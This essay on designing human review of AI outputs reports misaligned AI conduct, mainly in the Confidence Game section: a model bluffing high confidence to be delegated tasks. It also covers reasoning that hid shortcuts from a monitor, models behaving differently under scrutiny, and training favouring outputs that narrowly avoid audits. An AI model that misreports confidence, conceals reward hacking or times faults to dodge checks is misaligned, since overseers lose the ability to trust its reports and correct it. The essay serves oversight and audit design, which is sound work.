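In the value-of-review formula, a review is worth less when k, the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, falls. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and rejecting safe ones does no harm. At the testers' early catch rate of 17%, checking a command is worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous one is at least 5,900 times the burden of a check. At their later rate of 5%, the harm must be at least 20,000 times that burden.

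A longer queue can even reduce the total number of faults caught. Suppose a short queue contains F₁ faults that reviewers catch at a rate k₁, and a longer one contains F₂ faults that they catch at a rate k₂. The longer queue catches fewer if

F₂k₂ < F₁k₁.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty and a checker ranks them by suspicion. The table uses the catch rates from Wolfe's laboratory experiment:

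| Outputs read | Faults among them | Catch rate | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 most suspicious | 80 (50%) | 93% | 74 |
| 850 most suspicious | 85 (10%) | 84% | 71 |
| All 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 70% | 70 |

Reading every output takes more than 60 times as many reviews as reading only the 160 most suspicious ones, and it catches four fewer faults. This happens only if the extra outputs make reviewers less likely to catch the 80 faults among those 160. It may help to review the 160 first, separately from the rest. If reviewers still caught 93% of the faults in the first group and up to 70% of the 20 in the second, they would find as many as 88. They would probably catch less than 70% in the second group, since only 0.2% of its outputs are faulty.

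If reviewers read the most suspicious outputs first, tiredness affects only the later ones, so reading more can't reduce the number of faults they have already found. But an agent's permission prompts arrive in the order of its work, so a dangerous one may come last, when the reviewer is tired.

Suppose a session has 200 actions, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the user catches 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, a user who is asked about all 200 has an 8% chance of catching it. A checker that asks about only 20 actions, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, raises the chance to 15%. Asking about only 20 is better as long as they include the dangerous action at least 47% of the time.

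Heavy workloads can also lead reviewers to skip checks. In a mathematical model from *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers in a busy team choose to check fewer outputs to avoid holding up the rest of the queue. A team that measures its reviewers' catch rate in a quiet week may therefore overestimate the rate for a busy week.

### Ways to reduce reviewers' errors

Smaller queues have the most direct support, because the testers' catch rate fell. But the point at which performance falls must depend on the task, since Pesenti and colleagues found no decline over 150 galaxy pictures. A team can find its own limit by including cases with known answers and comparing catch rates early and late in a session.

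Planted cases provide that measurement and may also help people find real faults. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. When they added 50 displays with a T to every 250 ordinary ones and told students afterwards where the T was, students detected more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

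In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. If this holds for other kinds of review, planting crash-causing bugs in a queue of code changes would do little to help people find security holes. Planted cases also use up reviews. If one in every six cases were planted, 1,000 reviews would cover only about 833 real outputs, so the catch rate would have to rise by a fifth, for example from 70% to 84%, to catch the same number of errors.

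The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues asked 290 users of a medical labelling platform to look for cancerous blood cells. Users received feedback on a third of the images, for which the answers were known. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other, unlabelled images. Raising their share of the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the unlabelled images but increased false alarms.

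Asking for probabilities gave the team a way to correct the bias afterwards. With 20% cancerous cells in both sets, combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues then used probabilities instead, adjusting each person's answers and then the group average with

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original probability, p′ is the corrected one, and α and β come from the images with known answers. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, a 30% probability becomes 56%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". The miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Adjusting only the individual answers made misses more common, so the correction to the group average was essential.

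Showing the reason for a flag could help reviewers look in the right place. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. The general warning helped little. This suggests that "check the operating margin" would be more useful than "this draft may be unreliable", but Lijo didn't test a specific flag like this, and people may respond differently from an AI reviewer.

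A specific flag may also draw attention away from what the AI overlooked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges were especially bad at noticing information missing from clinical notes. It cites an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, but noticed omissions about as often as false statements. Reviewers who look only where the AI points may miss omissions they would otherwise have caught.

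Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer would prevent that answer from influencing them. The fact-checking experiment suggests that this would barely reduce accuracy on cases where the AI is unsure. Hiding the AI's probability on those cases lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with more than three points when people decided every case. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test asking for a judgement first and then revealing the AI's probability, but they estimated that the best statistical combination of people's judgements and the AI's probabilities would be right 75.3% of the time. That is hardly better than the 74.9% achieved by letting the AI decide the clear cases and people the rest.

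## When the model has reason to misreport its confidence

Letting the AI decide the clear cases and people the rest, as in the fact-checking experiment, works only if the AI's confidence shows which cases are clear. A confidence report can mislead for three reasons:

- The model may simply be miscalibrated, so that it is right on only 80% of the answers it rates at 95%.
- Training may have rewarded a habit of sounding sure. If people give confident answers higher ratings, training on those ratings makes confident wording more common, even on subjects where the model is often wrong.
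- The model may choose the report for its effect on the reader, by working out what the reader will do after each possible report.

Ordinary miscalibration doesn't depend on how people use the confidence ratings, and a team can correct it with a labelled sample. But if people review only answers rated below 90%, an answer rated 91% skips review. When training rewards answers that people accept without changes, a wrong answer rated 91% is more likely to be rewarded than the same answer rated 60%. Over many training cases, this can teach a model to give high ratings even if it never reasons about the review rule. A model that knows the rule and can reason about it could also inflate its rating in a single case to avoid review.

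A shift in confidence doesn't show which of these causes produced it. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested how confident and doubtful wording affected whether models answered a question or delegated it. Across 18 experiments with nine open-weight models, delegation rates under the two wordings differed by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a question had little to do with whether it could answer that question unaided, so wording alone can distort a referral rule even when the model isn't acting strategically. To choose a report for its effect, a model must reason about feedback or oversight beyond the task itself, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". OpenAI notes that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring.

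### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study deliberate misreporting with a game between a user and an AI agent. It has two rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The agent receives a task and privately learns its true chance of success, which in their experiments is 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one.
2. It reports high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent sends whichever report will earn it more over the two rounds.
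3. The user either does the task herself, which always succeeds, or delegates it to the agent.
4. If she delegates, she pays a fee and sees whether the agent succeeded. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.
5. She updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and its ability. An able agent draws easy tasks 80% of the time and a less able one 20% of the time.

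A completed task is worth 1 to the user, the effort of doing it herself is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, and the fee is 0.1 even if the agent fails. Doing the task herself leaves her with 0.5, and delegating leaves her with p − 0.1 on average, where p is the agent's chance of success. She should delegate when p is above 0.6. In general, for a task worth r, an effort e and a fee c, the threshold is 1 − (e − c)/r.

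Delegating a task in the game is much like using an answer unread, except that the user in the game sees every failure among the tasks she delegated. A review team may never learn of errors in the answers it left unread, so a falsely confident answer is less likely to be discovered with a review queue than in the game.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing its behaviour, and the user's beliefs match what agents actually do. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. The argument goes as follows:

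1. Suppose the user expects every agent, including strategic ones, to report honestly.
2. She then takes a high report to mean an 85% chance of success and delegates. After a low report, she does the task herself.
3. Honest high reports still end in failure 15% of the time, so she puts any such failure down to bad luck. It doesn't lower her opinion of the agent.
4. An agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. An honest low report would earn it nothing in that round.
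5. Strategic agents will bluff, meaning that they will report high confidence on hard tasks. The user was wrong to expect honesty.

To fix this, the agent has to lose something when it fails. If it were only paid for successful work, it could still earn the fee 15% of the time by bluffing.

A user who knows that strategic agents bluff may still benefit from delegating when an agent reports high confidence. With these chances of success, delegating is worthwhile as long as easy tasks outnumber bluffs by at least 1.8 to 1 among the high reports. Suppose half the agents are honest and, independently, half are able. Then half of all tasks are easy, and a quarter are hard tasks given to strategic agents. Even if strategic agents bluff on all their hard tasks, the ratio is 2 to 1 and the user should delegate. If only 30% of agents were honest and the strategic ones still bluffed on every hard task,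 the ratio would be about 1.4 to 1 and she should not delegate.

In the first round, a strategic agent also has to consider its reputation. If the user believes that strategic agents always bluff and starts out 50% sure that this one is honest, a single failure after a high report lowers her belief to 13%. How much the agent should bluff depends on whether her trust would survive:

| After a delegated high report, trust | The agent bluffs on every hard task |
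|---|---|
| survives even a failure | always |
| survives a success but not a failure | if the current fee matters more than 85% as much as the next one |
| ends whatever the outcome | if the current fee matters more than the next one |

The 85% is the chance that a bluff fails and loses the agent its next fee. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing altogether, because the user would then blame failures on bad luck again, and a failed bluff would no longer lose the agent a fee. Greater trust can therefore lead to more bluffing, since a trusting user forgives more failures.

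An agent may also under-report its confidence, because it can't be seen to fail if it isn't hired. But a low report on an easy task helps the agent only if the user treats low reports at least as favourably as high ones, which requires her to take low confidence as a sign of an easy task. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents would have to outnumber them to reverse the meaning of the reports. Under-reporting therefore occurs in equilibrium only when the user thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest, whatever the fee or the value of the task. If a review team reads low-confidence answers, an agent can no longer hide its failures by under-reporting, because the team sees the errors.

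### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, as the agent. The prompt gave it the true chance of success, so ignorance couldn't explain a false report. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on each round, and in each one they asked for 20 reports on each kind of task. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations.

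How much those bluffs mislead a user depends on how many hard tasks the agent receives. If an able agent and a less able one both reported as the model did, 1,000 tasks each would give:

| | Able agent | Less able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks reported as high | 786 | 197 |
| Hard tasks reported as high | 112 | 448 |
| Success rate after a high report | 76% | 36% |

If both agents reported honestly, each would succeed 85% of the time when it reported high confidence. With bluffing, the success rate for the less able agent's high-confidence reports falls far below the 60% needed to make delegation worthwhile. In a smaller test, the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when its prompt described it as less able, but that wouldn't raise its success rate to near 60%.

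The model's bluffing responded to the incentives. Where the user would trust high reports even if strategic agents always bluffed, its bluffing rate rose by 12 to 16 percentage points when the first fee mattered enough to pass the 85% threshold. The theory predicted such a rise only where a failure would end the user's trust, but the rise also appeared where trust would survive. The payoffs the model wrote down help explain this, because they implied a 68% chance of delegation where delegation was certain and less than half of the next fee where that fee was guaranteed. A model that understood the user better might therefore bluff more.

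In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chance of being right. It answered each question once with an ordinary prompt and once as an agent in the game:

| | Ordinary prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
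| Right answers among those rated 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

If a team didn't review answers rated 90% or more, 13% of those answers would be wrong with the ordinary prompt and 26% would be wrong in the game. Part of this increase comes from the fall in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and subtracting the same number of points from every rating wouldn't fix that. More than half of the ratings in the game were exactly 100%, and a cut-off can't separate answers that have the same rating.

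The researchers also calculated how much users would lose because of the bluffing in the first test. They defined the gains from delegation as how much better off a user is with an honest agent than with no agent. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of those gains. Knowing the agent's reporting habits would recover only 20 of those 68 percentage points. The other 48 are lost because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs. When easy and hard tasks both produce a high report, even a user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs can't tell them apart and has to delegate both or neither.

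These percentages depend heavily on the setting. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the experiment didn't measure. The users were mathematical rules, not people, and the tests covered only one model. Most importantly, the prompt instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, described it as strategic and stated that its signal didn't have to match the truth. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt, and the headline result came from the version with the lowest rate. The experiment shows that the model will misreport its confidence when it has a reason and permission, but not how often models do this in ordinary work, where they may be instructed to be honest and nobody has spelled out a reward for being trusted.

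### Paying for accurate reports

The user in the game can't penalise a failed bluff, apart from refusing to delegate again. A developer who can score reports against outcomes has a stronger tool, called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, charges the model (q − z)² for a report q, where z is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average charge is

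p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second part doesn't depend on the report, so the charge is lowest when q = p. Honest reporting is therefore the best policy if the score is the model's only incentive. The model's belief may still be poorly informed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that all proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they differ in how strongly they reward gathering evidence.

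The incentive to report confidence accurately changes when the report also determines what happens next. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed that an expert with a stake in the decision has reason to misreport, and designed payments to offset that stake. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what an overseer can do when the scoring rule is fixed and only the approval rule can change.

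In their example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, in the same units as the Brier score. An agent will therefore inflate its report by up to 0.3, because 0.3² = 0.09. The overseer can respond by requiring a report of 70%:

| True chance of success | Report when 40% is required | Report when 70% is required |
|---|---|---|
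| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% (approved) | 20% |
| 50% | 50% (approved) | 70% (approved) |
| 80% | 80% (approved) | 80% (approved) |

With the higher requirement, the overseer approves exactly the right actions even though some reports are false. But the model now reports 70% for every action whose true chance is between 40% and 70%. This doesn't matter for a yes-or-no approval, but a team that wants to use its limited reviews on the riskiest approved actions can't tell from the reports which of these are riskiest.

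The overseer also has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. An AI model acquires this relative value in training, and it's possible that nobody knows what it is. If it exceeds 0.36 in this example, an agent with slightly less than a 40% chance of success gains by reporting 100%, so no requirement can keep out all the bad actions. Small distortions are hard to detect from outcomes because the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distortion. Detecting a one-point inflation takes about 100 times as many cases as detecting a ten-point inflation.

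### Measuring confidence from outside

A team can choose cases for review using a separate measure instead of the model's stated confidence, such as how often repeated answers agree or how closely a case resembles past errors. Inflating the stated confidence then has no effect on which cases humans review. But repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, as happened on the medical questions in the queueing experiment. And if training rewards a model for doing well on a particular outside measure, its answers may come to satisfy that measure without becoming more accurate.

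The mathematics test suggests a simpler option: asking for a confidence rating in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the consequences. Ratings from the ordinary prompt were more informative than those from the game, although they were still about ten points too high on average. This method may stop working if the model can guess what the rating is for, or if its training has already tied high ratings to reward.

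Another option is to check the model's written reasoning for signs of doubt or of shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Training can make this evidence less informative too. In a small Google training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

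If a monitor had caught exactly the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, its miss rate would have more than tripled. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it missed would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The penalty discouraged reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, and training could reduce the penalty by changing the text without changing the solutions, so the result doesn't require any intention to conceal. Stated confidence may have the same problem. If a developer penalised a model whenever its stated doubts created work for reviewers, training could stop the model from expressing doubts without correcting its errors.

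### Checking confident answers at random

Random checks of the model's confident answers can show whether their error rate is rising, whatever the cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 26%, as in the mathematics test, a team would need to check about 150 confident answers before the change and 150 after it.

Whether checks would also discourage false confidence depends on their consequences. In the Confidence Game, the user already sees the outcome of every task she delegates, as if she audited every confident answer, yet strategic agents still bluff. She can't tell from one failure whether an agent bluffed or was unlucky, and the most the agent can lose is its next fee. In a single round, a bluff earns 0.1 and fails 85% of the time, so a charge of just over 0.12 per failure would make bluffing unprofitable while leaving easy tasks worth taking on. The charge would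 have to be larger if the team checked only some answers.

A penalty for confident errors can work only if the model has been trained or instructed to avoid it. If the penalty is too large, the model may do best to report low confidence on nearly everything, and reviewers would again have to check almost every answer. A team could remove the incentive to inflate confidence by checking all answers at the same rate, regardless of their confidence ratings, but the ratings would then no longer help it decide what to review.

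## What happens when the model knows the review rule

If a team reviews all outputs at the same rate, a model can't lower a fault's chance of review by choosing where to put it, but most of the reviews go to sound outputs. If the team concentrates its reviews on some outputs, a model that knows the rule could put its faults in the others. Arms inspectors face the same problem. In the early 1960s, the US arms control agency commissioned mathematical studies of how a limited number of inspections could enforce a treaty.

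In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an inspector who can make fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. Such models became known as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their use in arms control, accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

### How much checking deters a fault

Suppose a faulty output brings the model a gain g if it gets through and a loss L if a reviewer catches it, while a sound output brings it nothing either way. A reviewer checks the output with probability p and catches a fault with probability d, so the chance of being caught is pd. The average payoff from a fault is

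(1 − pd)g − pdL = g − pd(g + L).

A fault doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires

p ≥ g / [d(g + L)].

With g = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.5, reviewers must check at least 20% of outputs. If they caught every fault they read, 10% would be enough. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state deciding whether to break a treaty.

Poor reviewers can make deterrence impossible. Even if they check everything, they catch a fault with probability d, so deterrence requires d to be at least g/(g + L), or 10% in this example. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers who approved an agent's commands blocked about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and 5% later. To deter the model, they would have to check 59% of commands at the 17% rate, and even checking every command wouldn't be enough at the 5% rate.

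False alarms by reviewers also weaken deterrence, because they penalise honest work. If reviewers reject a share a of the sound outputs they read, and the model loses L each time, the required rate rises to

p ≥ g / [d(g + L) − aL].

The volunteers who checked face-recognition matches rejected a third of the true ones. With a false alarm rate that high, the team would have to check 50% of outputs instead of 20%.

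### When the inspector also responds to incentives

Avenhaus applies the game to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60, and each check costs the transport company 1.50. A passenger who rides without a ticket pays, on average, 60 times the probability of being checked, so buying one is cheaper if the company checks more than 5% of passengers. The company keeps the fines, so a check pays for itself on average if more than 2.5% of passengers have no ticket.

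Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If everybody paid, the company would save money by stopping the checks, and then nobody would have a reason to pay. In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers travel without a ticket.

Munich checked passengers at close to the formula's rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. He adds that the inspectors took too little account of how often, when and for how long different passengers travelled.

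A larger penalty may not reduce violations if the inspector can respond to it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the inspection game to an AI "solver" and an "auditor". When the solver's penalty rises, the auditor checks less often, and the solver's rate of violations stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In the laboratory experiments the paper cites, inspectors did check less when penalties were higher, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

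### Deterrence on a limited budget

A rule that sends only flagged outputs to reviewers sets p to zero for every passed output. How much this matters depends on whether the model can predict the checker's verdict. Suppose reviewers read every flagged output and catch half the faults in them. The lenient checker flags 80% of faults, so a fault has a 40% chance of being caught. A loss of 1.5g is then enough to deter a model that can't predict the verdict, but no loss is large enough to deter one that knows its output will pass.

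One remedy is to check some passed outputs too. After reading the 650 flagged outputs, the team with 1,000 reviews has 350 left, enough to check 3.7% of the 9,350 passed ones. If reviewers catch half the faults they read, they have a 1.9% chance of catching a fault in a passed output, which deters the model only if L is more than about 52g. Even if reviewers caught every fault they read, L would have to be more than about 26g.

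If L is only 9g, the team would have to check 20% of the passed outputs, which is 1,870 reviews. Together with the flagged outputs, that makes 2,520, or two and a half times the budget.

The team could check a larger share of the passed outputs by reading fewer flagged ones. If it drew all 1,000 reviews at random, it would check 10% of every pile, and a loss of 19g would be enough. But it would read only about 20 accidental faults instead of about 161, so random checking is worthwhile only if deliberate faults are a serious enough threat.

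The team can use its reviews better by checking more often where a fault is worth more to the model. In the earlier example, 500 of the passed outputs are security-related code changes. Suppose a fault in one of these is worth 5 to the model, a fault in any other passed output is worth 1, and L is 99. If reviewers catch half the faults they read, deterrence requires checking 9.6% of the security changes and 2% of the other outputs, or about 226 reviews in total. Spreading all 350 reviews evenly would check 3.7% of each group, which is too little for the security changes and more than necessary for the rest.

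Avenhaus notes that studies of arms control also concluded that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) applies the idea to people who may fake information to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. It gives each kind of information its own audit rate and treats the chance of detection separately from the size of the penalty.

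Security games extend this reasoning to a defender protecting many targets. The defender commits to a random pattern of protection, and the attacker studies the pattern and picks the most attractive target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes using them to divide reviewers between areas such as coding, medicine and law. The proposal focuses on the people and institutions around a model, such as annotators who might corrupt its training data, and doesn't assume that the model itself is the attacker.

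### Committing to the checks in advance

If audits deter the model from putting faults in passed outputs, reviewers will find nothing there and the audits will look wasteful. A busy team will then be tempted to move the reviewers elsewhere, and a model that can predict this has a reason to start putting faults in passed outputs again.

In 1966, Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can avoid the problem by committing to a random rule that the other side can verify. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, compares this to a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place. The inspector checks with essentially the same probability as without the commitment, but the other side now complies as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating.

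The other side is deterred only as long as inspections remain. Suppose there are ten periods and one inspection, which the other side can see. The other side gains 1 from an uncaught violation and loses 9 if caught, and an inspection always catches a violation in progress. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should choose each of the first nine periods with probability 1/19 and the last with probability 10/19. The other side complies until the inspection has taken place and then violates without risk of being caught, which it gets the chance to do 47% of the time.

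If each period instead had its own 10% chance of an inspection, the average number of inspections would still be one, but cheating would never have a positive average payoff. A review team can do the same by deciding independently whether to review each output, so the model can't use earlier reviews to predict later ones. The number of reviews then varies a little. With a 3.7% chance for each of 9,350 outputs, it would typically be within about 20 of 350.

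*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an organisation that announces an audit rate for each kind of claim and then receives claims from many people who may lie. In one example, half the people qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the organisation audits a fraction p of claims for the higher payment, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, while an honest claim for the lower payment is worth 1. Everyone who qualifies for the lower payment therefore claims the higher one when the audit rate is below 25%, and nobody does when it is above 25%. Doubling the penalty would halve the audit rate needed to deter false claims.

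Das and colleagues prove that an adaptive rule, which sets the audit rates after seeing how many people made each claim, can't guarantee the organisation a better result than rates announced in advance, under two conditions. Penalties must rise proportionally no faster than payments, and each person must be too small a part of the total to affect the audit rates. People respond only to the rates they finally face, so the organisation could have announced those rates from the start.

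The second condition is doubtful for AI. If one model writes all 10,000 outputs, a change in its behavior changes the whole mix of outputs, and so the rates an adaptive rule sets.

The result also assumes that the organisation can pay for unlimited audits. If the number of audits is fixed, each false claim can make other false claims less likely to be audited. Suppose 1,000 people make claims in the example above, and the organisation can afford 200 audits, all on claims for the higher payment. If everyone is honest, there are 500 such claims, and auditing 40% of them is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the higher payment, the audits cover only 20% of claims, and people gain by lying. Either situation can persist. With more than 250 audits, the organisation can rule out the dishonest one.

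A fixed review budget has the same weakness. If a model rated nearly all its answers as highly confident, the same number of audits would cover a smaller share of its confident answers.

### When false alarms fill the queue

A checker that catches more faults can deter fewer of them if it also raises more false alarms than people can review. Suppose again that flags only request a review, that reviewers catch half the faults they read, and that the model can't predict the verdict. The team can read all 650 of the lenient checker's flags but only 1,000 of the strict checker's 2,150, which it picks at random:

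| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault gets a flag | 80% | 95% |
| Share of flagged outputs that people read | 100% | 47% |
| Chance that a reviewer catches the fault | 40% | 22% |
| Loss needed to deter the model | 1.5g | 3.5g |

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a longer contest between a regulator and a company. When the regulator detects and penalises a harmful practice, the company can pay to redesign it into a modified violation, which the regulator then has to detect. The game can end up in one of three patterns: the company complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning.

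Better AI monitoring can stop the cycle of redesign, but only if the regulator invests above a certain threshold. Below it, more monitoring can create more enforcement work without reducing the total harm. The threshold rises if the company can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. When people with little time must review the flagged violations, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

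This is a theoretical result about companies, but something similar could happen with a model. If a developer trains away one kind of fault and it is replaced by a variant the checker doesn't recognise, reviewers may find plenty of faults each month without the total number of faults falling.

### What a model has to lose

It is much less clear what counts as a loss to a model than what a fine costs a passenger. A developer can reject an output, withdraw a permission, retrain the model or replace it, but these deter faults only if the model's choices respond to them. No one can simply look up g and L for a model, so the numbers above show how the quantities relate, but a team can't use them to determine a safe audit rate.

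The loss also has to affect the model's choice. Many models start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and a reviewer may find a fault long after the session ends. If the model's choice depends only on outcomes within the current session, L is zero and no audit rate will deter it. If the choice depends on what happens to later copies of the model, L could be very large, because one discovery might lead the developer to restrict or retrain all of them. But a model that plans that far ahead could also behave like the cheat in von Stengel's game, who complies until the inspections run out.

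Kim and colleagues note that, in tests, some models act differently when they recognise that they are under scrutiny. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence that a review rule deters faults in ordinary use.

In training, the loss has a much clearer meaning because the developer sets the rewards. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra if nobody notices it and loses 9 if a reviewer catches it. Its average reward is again g − pd(g + L). If reviewers check 30% of one kind of task and catch half the shortcuts they read, a shortcut there earns −0.5 on average, so training discourages it. Training still encourages shortcuts on kinds of task that nobody checks, where each one earns 1.

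After enough training, most of the remaining shortcuts could be in the unchecked tasks. As with inflated confidence ratings, this could happen without the model planning it, as long as the model can tell checked tasks from unchecked ones. Even if unnoticed faults earned no extra reward, training would remove faults mainly where reviewers looked, so a growing share of the remaining faults would be in unchecked tasks.

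The inspection formula suggests that a developer could save reviewers' time by checking very rarely and imposing huge penalties. With d = 0.5, checking one output in 1,000 would be enough if L were 1,999g. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues found a similar problem in contracts where a client can pay for a second opinion on someone's work. If the client can inspect at random, there may be no best contract, because the client can always lower the cost by offering a larger payment with a smaller probability. One remedy they propose is to cap the payment after an inspection at what the client would have paid without one.

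*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that rare, severe penalties work badly in training. With the average fine held constant, frequent audits with small fines did better than rare audits with large ones. When 2% of outputs were audited with a fine of 50, the trained model's win rate was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. A likely reason is that the model learns from the outputs sampled during training, so a fine that rarely appears among them has little effect.

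The same experiment compared random audits with targeted ones, which selected outputs where two automated scores disagreed strongly. Both improved the win rate by about the same amount per audit. Under targeted audits, an extra 3.7% of outputs had disagreement scores just below the cut-off, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 3.7% estimate was highly uncertain, with an interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. There was no large-scale avoidance of audits, since the targeted rule selected 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5%. But the small cluster below the cut-off would be expected if training had begun to favour outputs that narrowly avoided an audit.

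### Limits that don't rely on deterrence

A team that can't tell what would deter a model can instead limit the damage its choices could do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study an AI that completely shares its designer's goal or completely opposes it, and the designer doesn't know which. In their main example, the AI chooses who receives a medical treatment. Treating someone is worth +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating them is worth 0.

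The designer has two controls. A rate limit fixes how many people in each group the AI treats. An input restriction limits how well the AI's information can predict who will benefit.

Suppose a group has 900 people, of whom the treatment would help 400 and harm 500. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody, because treating everyone would give −100. Now suppose the AI can tell exactly who would benefit and must treat 400 people. An AI that shares the designer's goal treats the 400 whom it helps, for a total of +400. A hostile one treats 400 of the 500 whom it harms, for a total of −400. Lowering the limit to 200 people reduces both figures to 200:

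| What the designer allows | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 0 | 0 |
| Full information, 400 people treated | +400 | −400 |
| Full information, 200 people treated | +200 | −200 |
| Restricted information, 150 people treated | +150 | −50 |

Fudenberg and Liang prove that this balance holds for every group when the AI's inputs are unrestricted. If the treatment helps most people, gains and losses are measured against a baseline of treating everyone. A rate limit is still useful, because without one a hostile AI could treat all 500 people whom the treatment harms. But even with the limit, each possible gain comes with an equal possible loss.

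The result in the last row of the table is better because the AI is limited in what it can learn. The AI's inputs may identify people certain to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. In the best case, all 150 treated people benefit. In the worst case, 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a total of −50, so the possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

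The best restriction on the AI's inputs hides either clear benefit or clear harm, depending on what treatment usually does. Where treatment usually harms, the AI should be able to identify clear cases of benefit but not of harm. Where treatment usually helps, the designer treats most people anyway and needs the AI to find the exceptions, so the inputs should reveal clear harm but not clear benefit.

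Restrictions improve the odds most when the base rate is close to the point where treating and not treating are equally good, which is 50% here. If the treatment helps a share s of a group, the ratio of best-case gain to worst-case loss can approach 1/|1 − 2s| but not exceed it. For their three example groups, the limits are:

| Share whom the treatment helps | Highest ratio of possible gain to possible loss |
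|---|---|
| 4 in 9 | 9 |
| 7 in 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.25 |

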